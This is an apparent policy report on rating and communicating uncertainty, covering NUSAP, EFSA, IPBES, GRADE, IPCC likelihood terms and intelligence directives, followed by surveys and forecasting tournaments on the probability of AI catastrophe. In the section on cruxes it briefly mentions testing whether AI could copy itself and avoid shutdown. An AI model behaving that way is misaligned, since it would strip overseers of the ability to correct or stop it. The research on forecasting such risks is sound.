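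At a meeting in May 2005, Dutch experts ranked the uncertainties about air pollution that mattered for policy. The top three were which particles or other pollutants cause the harm, how many deaths exposure to fine particles causes, and how the risk varies between groups such as the old and the young. Emission data, measurement error and the year-to-year effects of the weather were not in the top three, although standard statistical methods handle those best. A range calculated from them alone would have left out the experts' main doubts. A minister who read the ranking would know to ask whether a standard based on particle size regulated the right pollutants.

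### What changed in Dutch reports

In 2005, the agency used the guidance for its yearly report on the state of the Dutch environment. *Uncertainty communication in environmental assessments* (Wardekker, van der Sluijs and colleagues, 2008) describes how the report used a translated version of the IPCC's likelihood terms with colour codes. The agency also separated uncertainty about future emissions from uncertainty about measuring them, and reported measurement uncertainty only where it affected the target. If measurements miss a fifth of a pollutant every year, for example, the error cancels out when the target is a 10 per cent cut, but not when it is a limit in tonnes. Users of the report still wanted to see both kinds of uncertainty every time, because percentage targets often turn into fixed limits later.

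Between 1996 and 2002, the agency's reports repeatedly revised the figure for ammonia emissions in 1995 as its understanding improved. The revisions were about as large as the uncertainty range it first printed for the figure in 2001. That range covered technical uncertainty but not doubts about the method, which were hard to show with a range. Policymakers found the changes very confusing, and the reports did not always make clear that the agency had recalculated the figure.

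Van der Sluijs and colleagues say that attitudes to uncertainty changed and that the agency communicated uncertainty better in its reports. Several of them designed the system, so they are a fair source on how it worked but not an independent one. They also say that not every project fully used the guidance, even though management had made it mandatory, trained staff and set up a support unit.

The forms probably took the least effort. Managers deliberately worked to change the agency's habits until six years after the newspaper article. The system lasted, and the agency issued a revised edition ten years after the first.

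### Why Europe's food agency prefers a probability

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, also tried NUSAP. In a 2015 case study for EFSA, Martijn Bouwknegt and Arie Havelaar applied it to a tool that ranks combinations of microbes and plant foods by risk. EFSA did not make pedigree scores its standard way of reporting. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) mentions NUSAP as a way to decide which uncertainties need more work. For the overall conclusion, it asks assessors to combine as many of the uncertainties as they can into a probability.

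A companion document, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), gives three main reasons to quantify uncertainty. Words such as "low uncertainty" are ambiguous. Words also tend to imply value judgements that belong to decision-makers, as "negligible" and "safe" do. Many decisions also involve comparing quantities, such as how much of a chemical people eat and how much would harm them. On this view, grades for evidence and agreement are useful but not enough, because decision-makers need to know the range of possible answers and how likely each one is.

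The procedure starts with a question that has a definite answer, at least in principle, such as "Does average exposure exceed 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day?" rather than "Is exposure high?" The assessors then list the weaknesses in their evidence and methods. They may grade each weakness on a scale, but Benford and colleagues tell them not to combine the grades with a formula or matrix unless they can justify that rule. This conflicts with averaging pedigree scores. It also conflicts with ecoinvent's practice of turning scores into variances, unless the variances have a good basis. EFSA's experts instead consider all the weaknesses together and judge one probability.

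EFSA adapted its scale of probability terms from the IPCC's and improved it by separating the main ranges, so "likely" means 66 to 90 per cent instead of 66 to 100. It also requires assessors to print the numbers beside the words every time. Experts who are very unsure can start with the whole scale, from 0 to 100 per cent, and cross out the parts they don't find credible. If they can't cross out anything, they report the answer as "inconclusive" or "unknown".

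EFSA's method would give the minister a more useful answer about the AI-enabled attack than the IPCC's "limited evidence, low agreement". A panel following it might exclude probabilities above a third and report "0 to 33 per cent". That is a wide range, but it rules out an attack being more likely than not.

### The dispute over numbers

EFSA tested a draft of its guidance for a year, and every panel applied it to at least one assessment. Some participants worried that probabilities would be subjective, be too precise or require extensive data. Benford and colleagues reply that scientific assessment involves judgement even when the data are good, and that experts who find a probability too precise should give a wider range. They also argue that experts can judge a probability for any well-defined question if they have some relevant evidence.

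The reply about precision works only if experts know how much they don't know. Benford and colleagues accept that experts tend to be overconfident and recommend formal expert elicitation to counter this. Because elicitation takes a lot of time, they reserve it for the uncertainties that matter most.

Maxim and van der Sluijs (2011) argue in *Quality in environmental science for policy* that focusing on quantifiable uncertainties makes science look more precise than it is and neglects the qualitative doubts that often decide how people use it. EFSA partly guards against this by requiring assessors to list, next to the probability, any uncertainty they could not include in it, and to make clear that the probability depends on their assumptions about that uncertainty. But readers can easily miss such a caveat, as happened with the Delphi-Facebook survey.

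Particulate matter shows where the two sides differ. Experts could give a probability that cutting diesel soot would save more lives than cutting the same weight of power-station particles. Because that question has a definite answer, the probability can reflect even deep doubts about the mechanism. But no probability would settle whether to ask about soot or about housing and diet. EFSA's method is better for answering a question that officials have already chosen, and the Dutch checklist is better for finding out whether they chose the right one, so an agency could reasonably use both.

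EFSA varies the effort by case so that it can require uncertainty analysis in every assessment without overwhelming its panels. In routine assessments, such as approving a product, the standard procedure already includes an allowance for uncertainty. Toxicologists, for example, often divide the dose that causes no harm in animals by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people. The assessors only have to check whether the case is unusual and, if it isn't, briefly say so. In an emergency, they judge all the uncertainties in a single step.

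### Four boxes for biodiversity

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which does for nature roughly what the IPCC does for climate, uses the IPCC's two dimensions of evidence and agreement. Instead of merging them into a single ladder from low to high, it names each combination:

| | Less evidence | More evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Established but incomplete | Well established |
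| Low agreement | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

The IPBES labels separate two situations that the IPCC's "medium confidence" combines. "Established but incomplete" is for findings where more studies would probably help, while "unresolved" means that many studies exist but they conflict. The labels are less informative about degree, since a finding with three studies and one with thirty may get the same label.

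The best-known estimate in the 2019 IPBES global assessment is that around one million species face extinction. IPBES rated it "established but incomplete" because part of it depends on a tentative figure for insects. IPBES put the total number of animal and plant species at about 8 million, three-quarters of them insects. In well-studied groups of animals and plants, about a quarter of species are threatened, a share IPBES rated "well established". Applying that share to the 2 million species that are not insects gives 500,000 threatened species. The tentative figure for insects, 10 per cent, adds another 600,000. If the true share for insects were 5 per cent, the total would be 800,000, and if it were 20 per cent, the total would be 1.7 million.

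The label is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it that more than half of the million comes from a tentative estimate about insects. A sentence saying so would be no longer than the label's definition.

### GRADE in medicine

The most widely used scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which doctors and health officials use. It began as an informal working group in 2000, and its users include the World Health Organization (WHO) and Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. Reviewers rate the whole body of evidence on each outcome, rather than rating individual studies or treatments. A drug can therefore have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-certainty evidence that it prevents deaths.

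The starting level depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at "high". Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who were treated with people who were not, traditionally starts at "low", because the two groups may differ in other ways. A newer option lets reviewers start at "high" if they use a detailed tool to assess such differences, and then mark the evidence down for the differences.

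Reviewers lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five problems:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that differ between studies without a good explanation
- studies of different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
- too little data to give a precise estimate
- signs that unfavourable results never reached publication

Observational evidence starts at "low", but raters can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is observational, but long-term smokers get the disease at many times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers get it more often than light smokers, so the rating rises to "high".

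| Certainty | What reviewers believe about the true effect |
|---|---|
| High | Very confident that it is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | Probably close, but it could be substantially different |
| Low | It may be substantially different |
| Very low | It is probably substantially different |

GRADE has some of the same faults as the pedigree matrix. Indirectness, the third problem on the list, is much like a low proxy score, and lowering the rating by the same amount for every problem is as arbitrary as averaging scores. GRADE also mixes spread with the quality of the evidence by lowering the rating for imprecision, so a reader who sees a wide range beside the word "low" may count the same weakness twice. GRADE partly makes up for this by requiring reviewers to explain each reduction, usually in a note under the table of results, which shows the reader whether "low" reflects small trials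 or badly run ones.

GRADE also does fairly well on agreement between raters. In 2013, Reem Mustafa and colleagues had two groups rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two raters scored about 0.3 by impression alone. With GRADE, the score rose to 0.66 among students of research methods and 0.72 among members of the GRADE working group. These raters had training, and many had helped develop the method, so busy officials might do worse. Still, the criteria greatly improved agreement even among the experts, whose unaided impressions agreed no better than the students' did.

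The findings are less encouraging on whether highly rated evidence is more often right. In a 2016 study, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues prepared weaker versions of the evidence behind results that Cochrane reviewers had rated "high". Professional reviewers graded this weaker evidence using an American version of GRADE, and the team checked whether its estimates matched the full results. The grades predicted this only slightly better than chance. The study covered only questions that researchers eventually answered well, but the pedigree studies lacked this kind of check, and a scheme can pass the agreement test and still do badly on this one.

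### Why some ratings became routine

A NUSAP workshop with nineteen experts is worth the effort for one important model, but no agency could hold one for every number it publishes. The Dutch agency and EFSA both kept a requirement that applies to everything by making it light for ordinary cases. If they had required the full analysis every time, staff would probably have ignored the rule or filled in forms without thinking.

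Timing affects whether a rating can improve the work. A Dutch team can fill in its checklist at the start of a project, when it can still choose another indicator or warn the client that the data are too poor. Some IPCC teams added their ratings at the end, when they could only describe the evidence they had. EFSA assessors use their list of weaknesses early to decide what to examine more closely, and later to judge the overall probability.

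Who does the rating also matters. GRADE reviewers usually judge trials that other people ran, so they have little to lose by marking them down. Dutch project teams judge their own studies, and EFSA's working groups judge their own assessments, although a separate panel reviews and adopts the result. People who rate their own work know it best but have the strongest reason to rate it generously. Petersen and colleagues warn about a related temptation to overstate the certainty of results when stakeholders do not think a problem is important.

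GRADE has the clearest link to decisions. A guideline panel has to consider the certainty of the evidence when it chooses between a strong recommendation, which most patients should follow, and a conditional one, which depends more on the patient. Panels therefore have a reason to want the rating, but the rating does not bind them. Paul Alexander and colleagues examined WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and found that more than half of the strong recommendations rested on low or very low certainty. Some of these were sensible, for example when a disease is deadly and the treatment is cheap and safe. Others may show panels overriding an inconvenient rating. But because the rating was printed beside the recommendation, critics could find and count the mismatches.

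## Whether readers understand and use the qualifiers

The critics who counted the WHO's mismatches were specialists who knew what "low certainty" meant, but most people who read a rated finding have never studied the scale behind it. In the experiments below, people read the same finding with different qualifiers and then said what it meant, how much they trusted it or what they would do. Most participants were members of the public, though a smaller group of studies, mainly about intelligence reports, tested officials and professional analysts.

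### What "very likely" means to the public

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, led the largest test of the IPCC's likelihood terms, published in 2014. His team gave IPCC sentences to 25 samples of people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. About 10,000 people took part, according to FERN's news report *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Most people who read that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent put the probability at around 70 per cent, according to Fordham Now, the university's news site. In an IPCC report, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent.

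The public read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. That makes well-supported findings sound weaker than they are and remote dangers sound more probable.

Printing the range beside the words, as in "very likely (90 to 100 per cent)", raised the share of participants who read the terms as the IPCC meant them from 27 to 40 per cent, and doubled it for the most extreme terms. This is a large gain from a small change, but most people still misread the terms, partly because they already have their own meanings for these words. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least 50 per cent and another who takes it to mean at least 75.

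Official scales differ too, and a minister could read reports that use different ones. "Likely" means 66 to 100 per cent in an IPCC report, 66 to 90 per cent in an EFSA opinion and 55 to 80 per cent in an American intelligence report.

A table of definitions elsewhere in the report does little to help readers interpret probability terms. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements containing the probability terms used by American intelligence agencies. Some participants saw the numerical range in brackets after the term, some could open a table in a new window, some could hover over the term to see its range, and some had no guide. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. People's readings overlapped with the official ranges by 66 per cent on average with brackets and by 32 per cent without a guide. This measure penalised people who gave a narrower range inside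 the official one. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* rescored the data without that penalty. Agreement rose in every format, but brackets still worked best.

Another approach is to fit the scale to its readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) measured what people took each term to mean, then set the boundaries where their readings agreed best. For climate reports, this produced four terms with non-overlapping ranges, which people understood better than the IPCC's terms. Four terms are probably too few for catastrophes, though, because the lowest would have to cover both 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

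In a note for an IPCC meeting in Oslo, Budescu (2016) recommended printing numerical ranges with the probability terms. Report authors could then narrow the range when the evidence allowed, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)".

### How IPCC authors read their own scale

The people who write IPCC reports also disagree about what the terms mean. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed 346 scientists working on the sixth round of reports, many of whom skipped questions. The scientists read phrases such as "likely, with medium confidence", both alone and in real IPCC sentences, and gave the range of probabilities they thought each one stood for.

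| Phrase | Answers inside the IPCC's range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The scoring was strict, since an answer of 60 to 90 per cent for "likely" counted as wrong. Under the IPCC's rules, "likely" means at least 66 per cent whatever the confidence rating. But "medium confidence" moved both ends of the experts' ranges towards 50 per cent and made the ranges about 3 percentage points wider.

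Readers can reasonably discount a probability when the analysis behind it may be wrong. But the author may already have allowed for the same doubt, as the IPCC did when it called the range for human-caused warming "likely" instead of "very likely". The reader would then discount the finding twice.

In the survey, 81 per cent of physical scientists followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53 per cent of social scientists, although only 16 physical scientists answered the question. When experts had to turn grades for evidence and agreement into a confidence rating, they gave slightly more weight to evidence. When evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14 per cent declined to give a rating. One expert commented that the two grades cannot "be squashed into a single confidence statement".

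### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one version, participants read that about 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some saw only that figure, while others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

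The table below combines the four experiments and gives effects in *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. At a *d* of 0.5, a randomly chosen member of the higher group scores above a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 64 per cent of the time.

| Effect compared with the figure alone | Numerical range | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
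| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly reduced trust in the figure, which is the right response to an uncertain number, but barely affected trust in the people behind it. A vague sentence about the uncertainty reduced trust more, perhaps because readers could imagine an error of any size. Ranges had much the same effect for immigration, which divides British opinion, and the effect did not depend on people's prior attitudes.

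Van der Bles and colleagues then repeated the test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Readers who saw the rate as 3.9 per cent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 found it slightly more uncertain than other readers did (*d* = 0.19), but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

In one experiment, halving or doubling the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain people found the figure. Participants apparently noticed that there was a range but did not know whether it was wide for a statistic of that kind. In another experiment, adding the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, which suggests that a label can be too mild for readers to notice.

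AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, concludes in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is a fair summary for official statistics, but van der Bles and colleagues deliberately studied facts about the past and present, not forecasts. Their experiments cannot rule out that a range of 2 to 41 per cent for the probability of a future massacre might make readers doubt that the forecasters know anything.

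### What people assume when there is no label

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested quality labels in two randomised trials during the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*). They used a graphic, based on one from the medical journal *The Lancet*, showing that eye protection cut the chance of infection from 16 to 5.5 per cent. The participants were American adults, matched to the population by age and sex.

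In the first trial, 949 people saw the graphic with the evidence labelled either "low" or "high". Those who saw "low" trusted the information less (*d* = 0.39), thought eye protection was less effective (*d* = 0.27) and were less inclined to wear it (*d* = 0.18). Calling the grade "certainty" instead of "quality" did not change these answers.

The second trial, with 1,191 people, added a version without a label. These are the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

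| | Low quality | No label | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |

People who saw no label gave significantly higher answers than those who saw "low", but their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who saw "high". Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. The averages are also consistent with a weaker interpretation, that people assume unlabelled evidence is fairly good and react more strongly to a "low" label than to a "high" one. Either way, leaving the label off weak evidence makes it look better than it is. The labels had no significant effect on people's intentions in this trial, so there is little evidence that they change behaviour.

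It is harder to say whether people were right to think eye protection less effective when the evidence was weak. The graphic showed the same numbers either way, but someone who already doubted that goggles do much good should move less towards those numbers if the evidence is poor. For an AI risk, the same reasoning could lead a reader to treat a danger as small because the estimate of it is poorly supported, which is the confusion Keynes warned against.

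Symbols can mislead as well. For its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, EFSA showed focus groups a table of sources of uncertainty, with plus and minus signs showing which way each might push the result. The least specialised group found the table confusing and thought the pluses and minuses cancelled each other out. Pedigree scores are no easier to interpret, so a row of them could well confuse people too.

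### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Intelligence reports have long given policymakers probabilities with separate quality ratings. The American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, has seven likelihood terms with fixed probability ranges, and analysts can add a confidence level of low, moderate or high. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids putting a likelihood term and a confidence level in the same sentence.

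A notorious example of this confusion dates from 2002, when American agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that this could have meant either that the claim was about 90 per cent likely to be true, or that analysts put the chance nearer 60 per cent and most of them agreed that the claim was probably correct. There was little discussion at the time of which was meant.

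Friedman and Zeckhauser also criticise later guidelines from two American agencies, which base confidence on a mixture of things, such as the amount and quality of information, gaps in knowledge and the risk of deception. An analyst has no obvious way to put all of these on one scale. They propose three separate ratings:

- how reliable the available evidence is
- how widely reasonable analysts disagree
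- how much the estimate could change with more information, which is close to what Gregory Lewis calls resilience

People seem to confuse likelihood and confidence when both come as short labels. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Confidence terms mainly shifted readers' probability estimates up or down, among analysts as well as others, when lower confidence should have widened the range around the estimate. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others also gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when asked for a best estimate and its limits at different points in the session.

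Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested formats meant to help readers understand and use confidence levels. Participants read about three overseas military operations, with the uncertainty given in words alone, with a table of numerical ranges, or with numerical ranges that changed with the confidence level. Across two experiments with 275 and 796 people, the numbers helped participants understand the probabilities but not the confidence levels, and their support for an operation did not vary with confidence as it should have. In a third experiment, with 510 people, participants also learned why the analysts were uncertain, and their approval corresponded better to the confidence level.

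### When officials decide

Friedman and Zeckhauser's main experiment used explanations instead of one-word labels, and tested people who make such decisions for a living. In 2016, 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College in Washington, 88 per cent of those invited, read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a threat to air travel. Each case gave a probability, such as a 60 or 75 per cent chance that the hostages were in a certain building. It then described how reliable the evidence was, how much analysts disagreed and how far the estimate could change. Each of these three descriptions had two versions, and participants were randomly given one.

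Officials responded to all of this information. The probability, the level of disagreement and the chance of learning more each affected their support for acting. The reliability of the evidence narrowly missed statistical significance on that question (p = 0.06), but it did affect whether they thought the action would be hard to defend in public. Their willingness to wait for more information followed a sensible pattern, on a scale from 1 to 7:

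| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The officials, who had no training in these distinctions, were most willing to act immediately when analysts agreed and further study was unlikely to help. In a companion experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated each one on the three points. They gave all three the same score only 17 per cent of the time, and the differences between scores varied with the subject of the question, so they did not come only from careless answering.

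These results seem to contradict Irwin and Mandel's, most likely because the formats differed. Readers have to guess what is wrong when they see "moderate confidence" but not when they see "analysts disagree." Duke's third experiment supports this explanation. But the War College officials also differed in experience from most of the other participants, and none of these studies compared one-word labels with explanations on the same group of officials. Qualifiers are also harder to miss in a two-paragraph vignette than in a long briefing.

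Numerical probabilities may make officials more careful. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser report that national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather information, than those who read vague ones. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident.

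Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a real decision in which a rating seems to have mattered. In 2007, analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but could not find the programme's other parts. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that he could report the programme only with low confidence. In Hayden's account, Bush replied that this made an attack very difficult to justify, and decided against one. Waiting also carried little risk, since the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, so it is hard to tell how much the rating contributed.

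### How far the public's results apply to policymakers

Professional experience does not seem to remove errors in judging probability. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 estimates in which 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners judged how likely statements about world affairs were to be true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys, and using words instead of numbers made no meaningful difference. Two minutes of training reduced the bias significantly.

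That study measured how officials form estimates, not how they read other people's, so it supports only part of the comparison. The case for printing numbers beside words probably applies to officials too, because even IPCC authors misread the terms, and the American officials who receive intelligence reports use a different scale from the IPCC's. Officials probably also confuse likelihood with confidence, although the direct evidence from professionals comes from 41 analysts, who are more used to writing such reports than to acting on them.

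The findings on trust and missing labels are less certain to apply to policymakers. A minister who gets a figure from a government department may trust it because of who sent it, whatever the format, and may be more likely than the public to assume that someone has checked it. The last point is a guess because Schneider and colleagues tested only the public.

Officials can also ask questions, which people in a survey usually cannot. During the hunt for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad at 95 per cent, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60. President Barack Obama asked why they differed. Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, while he had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistakes over Iraq. Friedman and Zeckhauser report, from Morell's memoir,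 that this discussion played an important role in how Obama approached the decision. Someone reading a published report on AI risk usually cannot question its authors, so the report needs to give the reason for each rating beside it.

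## Rating expert probabilities of AI catastrophe

Experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe often reach the public without the reasons behind them. CBS News, for example, put one in a headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from well-known people in the field, ranging from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) through 10 to 20 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for related research, yet their figures differ at least a thousandfold. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since one person may mean extinction and another a permanent loss of human control.

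Researchers have tried to get better numbers by surveying many experts, running forecasting tournaments, and having people who disagree work through the question together.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts runs the best-known survey. According to its *FAQ*, it ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but had not published the 2024 results by October 2025. The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but it gave different groups different versions of the question.

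| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing this outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the third answer should not be higher than the first. But the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent, probably because a specific story makes an outcome easier to imagine. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent had to contradict themselves, but the two medians cannot both be sound estimates from the same profession.

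The choice of summary matters even more than the wording. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean to about three times the median. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which was between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent. An official could truthfully tell a minister "5 per cent", "16 per cent" or "up to half of researchers see a serious risk".

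The event described also tends to change when others cite the estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the 14.4 per cent as a probability of extinction, although the question also covered disempowerment.

The sample is another problem, because researchers who agree to answer a survey about the future of AI may not be typical, just as people who go to events on AI risk plainly are not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at one such event at Harvard answered a similar question with a mean of 50.5 per cent before the event began. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and its links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity.

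Surveys can also ask what governments should do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This does not show how probable they think a catastrophe is, since someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably hold the same view.

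### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The participants went through four stages of discussion, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

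If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to reward accurate forecasts. For the long-term questions, the institute therefore rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. This method, called reciprocal scoring, has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, such as one on forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies. It assumes that forecasters get closer to the truth when they work harder, which may not be true when there is little evidence to find.

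These were the tournament's probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds, and the two medians differ by a factor of eight.

### Sceptics and the concerned

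The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with a smaller project to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. At the start the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10 per cent and the concerned group's was 25 per cent (the 0.001 and 0.25 that Lohn cites). By the end the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to receive attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

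Rosenberg and colleagues chose these people because they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap that Lohn uses to show how little experts agree is a worse guide to typical disagreement than the gap between the two groups in the 2022 tournament. The study also defined existential catastrophe unusually, as extinction or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million people for at least a million years. Even Lohn, who writes carefully, at one point calls the 25 per cent a probability of extinction, leaving out collapse.

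The two groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. They disagreed mainly about speed. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group's was that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

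Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They calculated that the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Seven years of evidence on this question would therefore settle about 5 per cent of the disagreement.

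### The 2026 forecasts

The institute now puts questions to the same experts again and again, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that this may help to separate real changes of mind from noise, which is hard to do with one-off surveys. The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's probability that AI will cause the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period:

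| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The 10 per cent applies only to the rapid scenario, and it will mislead anyone who reads it without that condition. A minister who gives the rapid scenario a one in four chance, and treats everything else as slow, would get about 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 per cent. These figures are also not comparable with the tournament's 3 per cent, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much more likely than extinction.

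The panel also considered an event whose forecasts might be checked within people's lifetimes, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent. Experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031.

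A forecasting question can seem clear until real events test it. The panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the round closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who had read only the 50 per cent figure might well have thought the forecast event had happened.

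### How the short-term forecasts have fared

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
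| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Unlikely things do happen, and because the four questions concern the same technology, their outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four. Still, forecasters who gave an average probability of 10 per cent to what happened underestimated the pace of the field. They overestimated progress in climate technology, where superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

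The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts made them much more accurate, but the median did not clearly beat the trend algorithm.

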